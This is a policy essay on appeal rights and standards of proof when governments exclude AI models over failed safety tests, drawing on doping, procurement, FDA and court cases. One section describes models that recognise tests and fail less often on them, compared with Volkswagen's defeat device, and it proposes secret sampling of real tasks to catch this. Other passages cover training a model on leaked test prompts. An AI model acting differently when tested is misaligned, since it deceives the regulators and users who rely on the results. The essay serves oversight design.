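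The scoring rules need particular care when another AI model does the scoring, as in about 17 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. The scoring model has its own biases, so the report should name it, give its instructions and state how often human experts agreed with it on a sample of the answers.

The transcripts are the most useful item for a developer, even if the agency shows them only in confidence. A summary is a poor substitute because its writer may have missed the mistake.

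The second team should use the same model version but write its own scoring software and set up the test environment itself. If it reran the first team's files, it would repeat errors like the misconfigured network. It should not see the first result until it has finished, or it might stop looking for problems once its own result matches.

Repeating an evaluation can cost much less than creating it. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy. Another 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 each would use about $2,000 of computing. The staff time to set up the network again would cost more than that, but an exclusion could cost a developer millions.

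## Which standard of proof and which appeal for which exclusion

A second team can catch a mistaken test result, but the law must still specify how sure an agency has to be before it excludes a model and who can overrule that decision. Existing procedures differ widely on both points. The table below also covers doping cases in sport, because a single failed laboratory test can immediately exclude an athlete.

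| Procedure | Who decides, and why | Notice | Burden and standard of proof | While the case is pending | Appeal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor debarment | Agency official, for misconduct or a serious breach | As the exclusion starts | Agency: preponderance. Company then shows present responsibility | Excluded | Federal court, deferential | About 75 days if no facts are disputed |
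| Supply chain exclusion (section 4713) | Agency head, for a supply chain risk | 30 days before, or afterward if urgent | Agency head makes written findings; no stated standard | Excluded once ordered, unless the court suspends the order | D.C. Circuit, deferential | Almost 7 months for Anthropic |
| Termination for cause | Contracting officer, for breach of contract | Usually before, with time to fix the problem | Government: preponderance | Contract stays ended | Appeals board or Court of Federal Claims, deciding afresh | No fixed limit |
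| FedRAMP revocation | FedRAMP, for an uncorrected problem | Before | None stated | Certified until revocation | No set appeal; a court, deferential | Two weeks in the July 2026 email test |
| FDA drug withdrawal | FDA, for lack of evidence that the drug works | Before | Maker: substantial evidence | On sale until the final order | Federal appeals court, deferential | 2.5 years for Makena |
| EU restriction of a model | European Commission, when "necessary and appropriate" | 10 working days before, or afterward if urgent | Commission: no stated standard | Restricted, unless the court suspends the measure | EU General Court, deferential on technical questions | No case yet |
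| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Before, or afterward if too imminent | Secretary: adequate evidence | Restricted | Department hearing, then district court, deferential | About 31 days to the hearing decision |
| Doping case | Independent panel, after a failed laboratory test | As the suspension starts | Anti-doping body: "comfortable satisfaction" | Suspended, for the most serious substances | Court of Arbitration for Sport | No fixed limit |

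Nearly all of these procedures give the excluded party reasons and a chance to answer at some point. Most also let the authority act in an emergency before hearing the other side.

Exclusion procedures differ in who bears the burden of proof. A drug maker loses if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas an agency that terminates a contract for cause must prove its own case. They also differ in how much courts defer to the agency. Contract judges decide the facts afresh, while the D.C. Circuit was more deferential in Anthropic's case.

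The choice of standard of proof and the choice of appeal affect each other. In a debarment, the agency must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, but one of its own officials decides whether it has, and a court later reviews only whether the official's reasoning was adequate. A developer might be safer with a lower standard of proof and an independent judge than under this arrangement.

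### A threshold based on the cost of errors

An agency can work out how sure it should be from the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, C1 the cost of a false exclusion and C2 the cost of a false clearance. Excluding the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Admitting it is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is *p* × C2. The agency should exclude the model when admitting it has the higher expected cost:

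*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1, which is the same as *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a false clearance and a false exclusion are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, the preponderance standard. If a false clearance is nine times as harmful as a false exclusion, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a false exclusion is three times as harmful as a false clearance, the threshold is 75 percent.

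Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives an equivalent rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing and drug approval. He points out that the preponderance standard treats both mistakes as equally bad, although one is often far worse. For example, even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a license to a nuclear power plant.

The model in the earlier example failed a test and has a 31 percent chance of being unsafe, or odds of 4 to 9. Excluding it makes sense if a false clearance does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false exclusion. But the agency couldn't find by a preponderance of the evidence that the model is unsafe, because it is more likely to be safe.

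A short suspension could still be justified. Suppose that suspending a safe model for 30 days would cost its developer and customers $2 million, and leaving an unsafe one in use for that time would do $10 million of harm. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 10), or about 17 percent, so the agency should suspend the model.

Shortening an exclusion doesn't automatically lower the threshold, because an unsafe model also does less harm in 30 days than in three years. But the harm from a false exclusion often grows faster than the exclusion's length. Customers may put up with a month's interruption, but after a year many will have moved to a rival for good. The agency can also use the 30 days to retest the model.

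How much worse a false clearance is than a false exclusion can also decide who bears the burden of proof. In the same example, 10 percent of models were unsafe before testing. If a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false exclusion, an untested model is exactly at the threshold for exclusion. If it is ten times as bad, the agency should exclude every model that hasn't passed a test. An official who raises the estimate from nine to ten is in effect requiring developers to prove that their models are safe.

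### Where the formula falls short

The two sides will disagree about how much harm an exclusion does. A developer will count all its lost sales, but society loses much less than the developer if customers switch to an equally good rival. But excluding one of only a few capable suppliers makes the government more dependent on the rest, which an official deciding a single case may overlook.

A low threshold also makes it easier for officials to punish critics. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed in its own case. If officials had to show only a 10 percent chance of danger, they could find a safety reason to exclude almost any developer they disliked, and other developers might keep quiet to avoid the same treatment.

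The probability may be just as uncertain. An agency might know only that the chance of danger is between 10 and 50 percent. Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether the same action is justified under every credible reading of the evidence. If the threshold for exclusion is 25 percent, excluding the model fails that check, so the agency should do more testing or choose a milder measure, such as limiting what staff use the model for.

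The formula also leaves out how the rule changes developers' behavior. For laws meant mainly to influence conduct in advance, Kaplow derives a different threshold by weighing the harmful acts that a stricter rule would deter against the harmless ones it would discourage. That approach suits cases of falsified test results, since part of the reason to exclude the developer is to deter others. It also matters for voluntary testing, because developers may stop giving CAISI early access if a weak result could get them excluded from a market.

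Congress or the agency should set the standard of proof for each type of exclusion in advance, rather than have an official, during a dispute, weigh the harm of wrongly excluding a system against the harm of wrongly allowing it. This loses some accuracy, because the balance of harms varies from case to case, but it makes the rule much harder to manipulate.

### Who should have to prove what

Some people think the developer should have to prove that its model is safe. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) supports this for the most advanced AI, by analogy with aviation, drug and nuclear regulation. The developer knows its model best and can usually produce the evidence most cheaply. If it has to prove safety, it also can't benefit from leaving out a test that its model might fail.

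The required proof may not exist. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends this burden for a single, centralized project to build very advanced AI. But it acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting) for models much more advanced than those of 2025. It recommends that the project stop at that point. That may be reasonable for a project with such high stakes, but an agency that applied the same rule to office software might be unable to buy any. Nuclear regulators at least give applicants a target of less than one expected large core meltdown per 10,000 years. NIST's risk framework for AI sets no comparable limit.

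The opposite view is that the government should have to prove the model dangerous, because it is making the accusation. Mukundan and colleagues put the burden on whichever institution relies on a claim, and say it must not treat uncertainty as proof against someone. They write about people judged by AI, who often lack the means to disprove a claim about themselves. A large developer has those means, so the argument is weaker for an ordinary purchasing decision, though it is stronger when an agency publicly calls a company dangerous.

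But if the government always had to prove that a model is dangerous, many unsafe models would stay in use, because agencies such as the EU's AI Office have few testers and depend on developers for much of their information.

One compromise, which anti-doping bodies already use, is to make the agency prove its case but let it rely on a failed test from an accredited laboratory. The developer then has to show that something was wrong with the test. This way the agency doesn't have to defend its method from scratch every time, and the developer knows what it has to answer.

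### How a doping case works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for most international sport. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, a typical case goes as follows:

1. First result. A laboratory tests part of the athlete's sample (the A sample) and finds a banned substance.
2. Suspension. For steroids and other substances in the strictest category, the athlete is suspended as soon as the notice arrives. Athletes can get the suspension lifted by showing that they are likely to be cleared, which takes concrete evidence but slightly less than an even chance of winning. A single arbitrator hears any appeal, and the main case continues in the meantime.
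3. Second sample. The athlete can have the laboratory analyze the rest of the sample, the B sample. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), the athlete and two representatives can watch the laboratory open it. If it doesn't confirm the first result, the finding counts as negative and any suspension based on it ends.
4. Charge and hearing. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* gives the athlete up to 20 days to accept the charge or contest it. If the athlete asks for a hearing, an independent panel decides the case.
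5. Appeal. Either side can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

The anti-doping body must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard is higher than a balance of probability (preponderance of the evidence) but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The panel also considers how serious the accusation is.

The panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the rules. To overcome this, the athlete must show that the laboratory probably broke a rule and that the breach could reasonably have caused the result. The burden then shifts to the anti-doping body, which must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the breach did not cause the result. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, part of New Zealand's rules, gives an example. If officials failed to notify an athlete properly that the laboratory would open the B sample, they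 could meet this burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

A laboratory that reports a false positive with consequences for an athlete must immediately stop all affected testing. WADA can also suspend its accreditation, and the laboratory can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. If the laboratory hasn't fixed the problem in time, the affected testing remains stopped during the appeal.

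In WADA's regular checks of laboratories, two unrelated false positives within 12 months are grounds for suspension, but it takes three unrelated false negatives. WADA evidently considers it worse to accuse an innocent athlete than to miss a guilty one. An agency testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon might reasonably consider it worse to miss a dangerous model than to flag a safe one.

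### What AI regulators could borrow

The shifting burden would work well for disputes about test settings. Suppose a developer shows that the testers probably switched off a filter that their published method required, and that this could have caused the failure. The agency would then have to prove that the model would have failed anyway, most simply by rerunning the test with the filter on. In its harmless error ruling in Anthropic's case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit expected the company to show that earlier notice would have mattered.

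The presumption should cover only whether the testers ran the test properly. In most doping cases, the presence of the substance is itself the violation, so the laboratory's finding nearly decides the case. Failing a jailbreak test isn't itself a harm, so the agency would still have to explain why the failure makes the model unsafe for the use in question.

WADA's rules also presume that a testing method is scientifically valid, but only if WADA approved it after consulting scientists in the field or if it has been peer reviewed. An athlete who wants to challenge the method must first notify WADA, which can then join the case. A secret government benchmark would be unlikely to meet either condition for this presumption, so an agency that used one should have to defend its validity.

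The second-sample rule reduces false exclusions but increases false clearances. In the earlier example, 80 unsafe models and 180 safe ones failed the first test. Suppose the agency tests all 260 again, with independent errors, and excludes only those that fail twice. It will exclude 64 unsafe models and 36 safe ones. False exclusions fall from 180 to 36, but false clearances rise from 20 to 36 because 16 of the unsafe models pass the second test. The rule prevents nine false exclusions for each false clearance it adds, so it is worth having unless a false clearance is more than nine times as harmful as a false exclusion.

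A model that fails one test and passes an equally good one has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the same as before either test. In sport, a failure followed by a pass clears the athlete of the charge based on the test, even though WADA acknowledges that the first result may have been right, since a substance can break down in storage. Athletes can provide only a limited amount of urine, but testers can run a model many more times. An AI agency would therefore do better to combine all the results than to let one pass cancel a failure.

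"Comfortable satisfaction" is probably too high a standard for excluding a product. It makes sense for athletes, who may lose their reputation and years of a short career. By the error-cost formula, a standard above 50 percent is right only when a false exclusion is worse than a missed one. That could be true of a finding that a developer lied about its tests, but it is unlikely for a decision to keep one model version off a sensitive network.

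### Choosing an appeal body

Different appeal bodies are good at correcting different mistakes. A more senior official in the same agency can review a decision quickly, read any secret prompts and fix an obvious error, such as a report about the wrong version. But that official may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. Vanda lost both of its appeals within the FDA, and Hegseth refused to reconsider his own decision.

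A retest by a second laboratory is the best way to settle whether the first result was a fluke or came from a bad setting, but not what the test measures or whether the law allows the exclusion. The second laboratory shouldn't get most of its income from the agency, or it may hesitate to contradict the agency.

An independent technical panel can judge whether a test measures the right thing and whether the agency read too much into the result. The Makena panel did this well, but suitable panelists may be harder to find in AI, where many experts have worked for a developer or one of its rivals. The agency should be allowed to reject the panel's advice only for scientific reasons of comparable quality, as the EU court required in *Pfizer*.

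Courts are slower and usually know less about the technology, but they are independent of the agency and can order it to change its decision. They are also best placed to deal with pretext, retaliation and officials who exceed their powers. For example, a retest would not have helped Anthropic.

Sport combines some of these strengths by sending appeals to specialist arbitrators. In a dispute about a testing method, the arbitrators must appoint a scientific expert if WADA asks for one. An AI tribunal could work similarly, but the developer should have the same right to request an expert.

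Matching these bodies to the severity of the exclusion might give something like this:

| | Mild | Serious | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | One office leaves a model version off its list | The government removes a product line everywhere, or debars the developer | A widely used model appears to help people build weapons |
| What the agency must show | A sensible reason | Preponderance, with a presumption that an accredited test was run properly | Adequate evidence of grave harm in the near future |
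| When the exclusion starts | At once | After the developer has answered | At once, for 30 days at most |
| First appeal | A more senior official | A retest or technical panel, depending on the objection | A retest within days |
| Further appeal | A court, for legal errors only | A court | A single judge, who can lift the order quickly |

A mild exclusion justifies little more than an explanation and a chance to have the decision reconsidered. The developer can still sell the model elsewhere, and a formal hearing could cost more than the contract is worth. If other offices start copying the decision, though, the agency should treat it as a serious exclusion, because the combined effect may be close to debarment.

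In serious cases, courts should defer more to an agency when a retest or an independent panel has confirmed its finding. They should examine a finding more closely when it rests on one official's judgment, particularly if that official was also negotiating with the developer. This would give agencies a reason to accept outside checks before anyone sues.

The 30-day limit on emergency orders would force the agency to gather better evidence. The agency could suspend the model with a 31 percent chance of being unsafe, provided the possible harm was grave and imminent, and order an independent retest. If the model failed again, the agency would have enough evidence to exclude it for longer under the preponderance of the evidence standard. If it passed, the agency would have to let the model return unless it had other evidence.

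## How a right of appeal could be gamed

A developer can use an appeal to keep an unsafe model on sale, and officials and rivals can misuse the same procedures to keep a safe one off the market. Most of these abuses can be countered, but the countermeasures take time or money, or make it harder for an honest developer to check the evidence.

### Learning the test

A developer that appeals will want the prompts its model failed. Once it has them, it can train the next version to refuse those prompts and little else. Test material can also get into training data by accident, as may have happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Either way, passing the same test later is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

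The simplest protection is for the agency to publish sample questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark, but score the model on questions nobody outside the agency has seen.

Hidden questions risk measuring something slightly different from the published ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this in a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. One of these was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measured knowledge. Its hidden questions gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at, so scores rose although the models served users no better. The pattern disappeared when the hidden questions weighted each ability exactly as the public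 ones did.

Dave and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't predict any real market, and that it is unclear whether the result applies where a regulator decides what can be sold, as the FDA does. They also chose the weights themselves. Still, an agency could cheaply check for this problem by giving both sets of questions to several older models that can't have seen either set. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the sets probably measure different things.

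Holding back questions doesn't help a developer that thinks one of them is faulty, but the agency can show the whole test to a neutral expert, who checks the developer's specific objections, such as whether the scorer rejected a correct answer. The test stays usable, though the expert won't know the model as well as the developer's engineers do.

The agency can also show the developer the prompts and then retire them. This gives the developer the best chance of finding errors, but it uses up questions. If an agency has 600 questions and each appeal reveals 100, it will run out after six appeals. Elaborate hacking tests like Zero Energy are even harder to replace. A replacement test may also be harder or easier than the original, so the agency would have to run some models on both to compare results.

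A neutral expert is probably enough for most appeals. Revealing and retiring the questions makes sense when the exclusion is severe, or when the expert finds a problem that only the developer's engineers can resolve.

### A score nobody can check

Too much secrecy can be just as harmful. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a statistical score that the software company SAS calculated. The score compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average. The district defined effectiveness by these scores and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

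SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never checked the results. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score on its own and that rerunning the analysis for everyone would be very costly.

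In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. HISD*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' union's due process claim proceed (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). Judge Stephen Smith relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use after their urine samples were destroyed. An appeals court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves, even though they knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director.

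Smith wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. He didn't order SAS to reveal anything.

His ruling was not a final judgment, because the two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no independent way to test or challenge them.

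An AI developer could use this reasoning to demand a way to check that the agency scored its model correctly. It would first have to show a protected interest, which most of the teachers had through their contracts. It probably couldn't use the case to argue that the test itself was bad, since Smith rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were an irrational measure of effectiveness, saying the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

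The agency would have a better reason for secrecy than SAS did, because publishing the questions would spoil the test. But a compromise is possible along the lines of *Banks*, where the controllers wanted to repeat their test. A developer can do that through a neutral laboratory without seeing the questions. An agency that bought a secret test from a private company and couldn't itself explain the score would be in much the same position as Houston.

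### Retesting until the model passes

A developer that can request unlimited retests will often get a model through by luck. If the model has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

The effect depends on how the agency combines the results. Suppose a model passes if it complies with at most 5 of 100 malicious requests. A model that complies with 7.8 percent of such requests in the long run is over the limit but still has a 20 percent chance of passing. A model with a long-run rate of 4 percent is within the limit but has only a 79 percent chance of passing.

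| Rule | Chance that the 7.8 percent model passes | Chance that the 4 percent model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 100 requests | 20% | 79% |
| Pass any one of five tests | 67% | Over 99% |
| Pass at least three of five tests | 6% | 93% |
| Pool all 500 requests and allow 25 failures | 1% | 89% |

Both of the last two rules distinguish the two models better than a single test does. Pooling is stricter and lets the agency calculate one failure rate from all the evidence. The agency should choose the rule and the number of tests before it sees any results, and use fresh requests each time. The four extra tests add little work when the prompts are automated, but they could matter when each run takes many hours.

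Pooling works only if the developer submits the same model each time. If it retrains the model between tests, the earlier results describe a different version, and an unsafe version gets another chance to pass by luck. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates a system that re-entered the market 24 times. Each version had a 70 percent chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2 percent. Otherwise it was unacceptable, with a failure rate of 5 percent, exactly at the limit. Testing each version from scratch certified at least one unacceptable version in 23 percent of the simulations.

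Halving the allowed chance of a wrong certification after each try cut that figure to 1 percent, but cleared only 21 percent of the acceptable versions and almost none after the fifteenth try. Another rule, which made the standard easier to meet after each success, cleared 92 percent of acceptable versions but certified at least one bad version in 34 percent of the simulations.

These results come from simulations, not tests of real AI systems. They also depend on the bad versions being borderline. When the bad versions failed 8 percent of the time, deVadoss found that testing each version afresh almost never certified one, because each test had 400 trials. An agency that can run large tests therefore needs to worry less about repeated submissions. Before each new attempt, it could also ask the developer to explain what has changed, which would discourage resubmitting nearly the same model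 in the hope of a better result.

### Delay, and what bid protests show

If an exclusion is on hold during an appeal, a developer can gain from appealing even when it expects to lose. Makena's maker, for example, kept selling the drug throughout its dispute. An agency can gain by being slow if the exclusion stays in force during the appeal.

US bid protests are the best evidence of how often companies abuse a right to object. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and if it files promptly, the agency normally has to stop work on the new contract until GAO decides. If the company holds the old contract, the agency may pay it to keep working in the meantime, which gives it a reason to file even a weak protest.

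Congress has worried about this. The defense act for fiscal 2026 includes a "loser pays" provision, which would penalize unsuccessful protesters in some circumstances. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), written by three lawyers at Covington & Burling, argues that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests. Law firms earn money from protests, but the figures, from GAO (2025), mostly support them:

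| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Sustained, of those decided on the merits | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 85 of 581 (15%) | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 59 of 455 (13%) | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 188 of 608 (31%) | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 61 of 386 (16%) | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 53 of 380 (14%) | 52% |

The effectiveness rate is the share of protests in which the company got some relief, either because GAO sustained the protest or because the agency chose to take corrective action. In 2025, GAO sustained about 3 percent of the protests it closed, so nearly all the relief came from voluntary corrective action.

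The 14 percent sustain rate doesn't show that protests are mostly frivolous, because agencies tend to give in when a protest is strong, which leaves GAO to decide mainly the weaker ones. The 52 percent figure doesn't prove that half were justified either, because an agency might reopen a decision just to avoid a fight. GAO notes that agencies don't report why they take corrective action.

The number of protests is also weak evidence about abuse. Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025) reports that protests have fallen 40 percent since 2016. But Covington (2025) thinks the latest drop is probably due to changes in federal purchasing that sharply reduced the number of contracts awarded.

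GAO's best protection against delay is its 100-day deadline, which it met in every case in fiscal 2025. According to its November 23 report, it did so again in 2026, after extending deadlines by up to 43 days because of a government shutdown. A similar deadline for AI appeals would limit what a developer could gain by stalling. But short deadlines leave little time for evidence. GAO held hearings in only three cases in 2025, whereas a dispute about how testers configured a model may require questioning the testers.

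Penalties for losing are riskier than deadlines. A large developer could easily afford them, but a small one might drop a good appeal. If Congress wants a penalty, it should penalize only appeals with no reasonable basis.

### Choosing a friendly court

E-cigarette makers showed how companies can choose which court hears their case. The law lets anyone "adversely affected" by an FDA refusal sue in the D.C. Circuit or in the federal appeals court for the region where they live or have their main place of business. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is based in North Carolina, so on its own it could have used only the D.C. Circuit or the Fourth Circuit (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). To get into the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, it filed jointly with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association.

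E-cigarette companies had a clear reason to appeal to the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the FDA while other appeals courts had rejected challenges to the agency's refusals. Companies then flocked there, according to advocates quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub* (2025). The FDA said that 75 percent of e-cigarette appeals were going to that court, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Supreme Court Backs RJR, Broader Legal Challenges to FDA*.

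In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* that retailers can sue over the FDA's refusal to let a product be marketed. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's reasoning that retailers also either lose the profit from a refused product or risk prison if they sell it anyway. ABA Journal reported that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, calling the joint filing an "end run" around the limits on where companies can sue. The Court didn't decide whether every company in a joint filing must be entitled to use the chosen court, because the FDA raised that argument too late.

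An AI developer could do the same if a law used similar wording, since its models have resellers and business customers in every state. Congress can prevent this by sending all appeals to one court, as the 2018 supply chain law and the FRONTIER Act do. But if that court makes a mistake, no other appeals court can disagree with it, and such disagreements are a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. The particular judges a developer draws also matter more when only one court hears appeals.

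### When the developer cheats on the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After researchers at West Virginia University found high emissions in road tests in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for over a year, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference.

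The Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the discrepancy. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software only after this refusal, in September 2015.

The Volkswagen case is a good argument for keeping some exclusions in force during an appeal. If Volkswagen could have sold its 2016 models while it argued with the regulators, it would have had much less reason to tell the truth. Refusing to approve the models worked because the regulators had a specific unexplained result, and the company knew the explanation.

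The argument is weaker where those conditions don't hold. A developer that disputes whether a jailbreak test measures real danger may have nothing to confess, and excluding it for longer won't settle the question. A small developer might admit to something it hadn't done just to get its model back on sale. Some developers won't know whether their model recognizes tests, because a model can learn to do so without anyone programming it to. A sensible rule would keep the exclusion in force while the developer fails to answer a specific question that it should be able to answer, and would have the model retested promptly once the developer answers.

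Road tests caught Volkswagen because the software didn't treat them as official tests. deVadoss proposes a similar check for AI. An auditor would secretly pick a random sample of a system's real tasks in advance, publish a coded record of the selection so that nobody could change it later, and check the results afterward.

In the calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 6 percent had to meet a 5 percent limit over 400 trials. If it recognized every ordinary test and failed 60 percent less often on them, it passed 74 percent of the time. When it was tested on a secret sample of real tasks, it passed 0.2 percent of the time. An independent person has to judge the results from the secret sample, and on a federal system that person might have to read confidential work. Secret sampling also isn't possible before people start using the model, although a small trial deployment would help.

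### Officials who change the test or claim urgency

Officials can misuse retests as easily as developers can. In the earlier example, the model with an acceptable 4 percent failure rate has a 21 percent chance of failing each test. An agency that wanted to exclude it could run five tests and have about a 70 percent chance of at least one failure to cite. A rule that fixes the number of tests in advance therefore has to bind the agency too.

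Agencies can also announce one standard and apply another. In a competition for military satellite terminals, the Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified when they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million. The Air Force chose a rival's $180 million terminal, which needed modification and would have to be certified again afterward. ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known this was allowed.

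GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either apply the standard it had announced or reopen the competition. The Air Force refused, citing cost, delay and national security, though it didn't claim that the decision had any error of fact or law. GAO pointed out that the Air Force had waited more than a month to raise these concerns while letting the rival continue work, which made changing course slower and more expensive. ATP was left with little more than the cost of its protest.

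GAO didn't see a systemic flaw in this, and it reported that no agency refused its recommendations in fiscal 2026. But its decisions are only recommendations. If an AI appeal body also lacked the power to give orders, officials who lost an appeal could then cite national security to avoid complying.

Some complaints about a changed test are unjustified, as the e-cigarette makers' defeat in *Wages* showed. Written reasons, like those the FDA must give when it changes an agreed trial, would make it easier to tell an honest update from a manipulation, though they would slow the agency down a little when a new attack appears.

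False claims of urgency are harder to prevent, because officials often hold the evidence. Even the judges in Anthropic's two cases disagreed about whether the Pentagon's haste was justified. An emergency order that expires after 30 days limits the harm, but only if officials can't renew it on the same facts. Requiring officials to record when they first learned of the danger would also help, because one who had known for three months would have trouble explaining why there was no time to warn the developer.

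Congress could also make the agency pay a developer's legal costs if a court finds that it had no reasonable basis for claiming urgency. US law already lets some small businesses recover their costs when the government's position wasn't "substantially justified", but the largest AI developers are far too big to qualify. The main drawback is that honest officials might hesitate in a real emergency, so courts should judge whether the claim was reasonable based on what officials knew at the time, even if the model later turned out to be safe.

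### Complaints from rivals

Competitors can use safety complaints to delay each other. Makers of brand-name drugs have filed "citizen petitions" asking the FDA to hold back cheaper generic versions, often alleging problems with safety or testing. Congress responded in 2007 by forbidding the FDA to delay a generic drug because of such a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must now answer these petitions within 150 days.

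An AI developer could do something similar by reporting a jailbreak of a rival's model just before an agency chooses between them. The agency should respond by testing the rival's model, and exclude it only if the test confirms a serious problem. It should also ask who paid for the research, and try the same attack on the complainant's own model. All four chatbots that GAO tested produced attack plans, so a developer that reports a rival's weakness may well have the same one.

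These checks could delay the response to a real danger by a few days, and asking about funding may discourage some researchers from coming forward. Agencies shouldn't discourage rivals too much, because they know the technology and have good reason to look for mistakes. ATP was a losing bidder with an obvious interest in the contract, and it correctly argued that the Air Force had applied a different standard from the one it announced.
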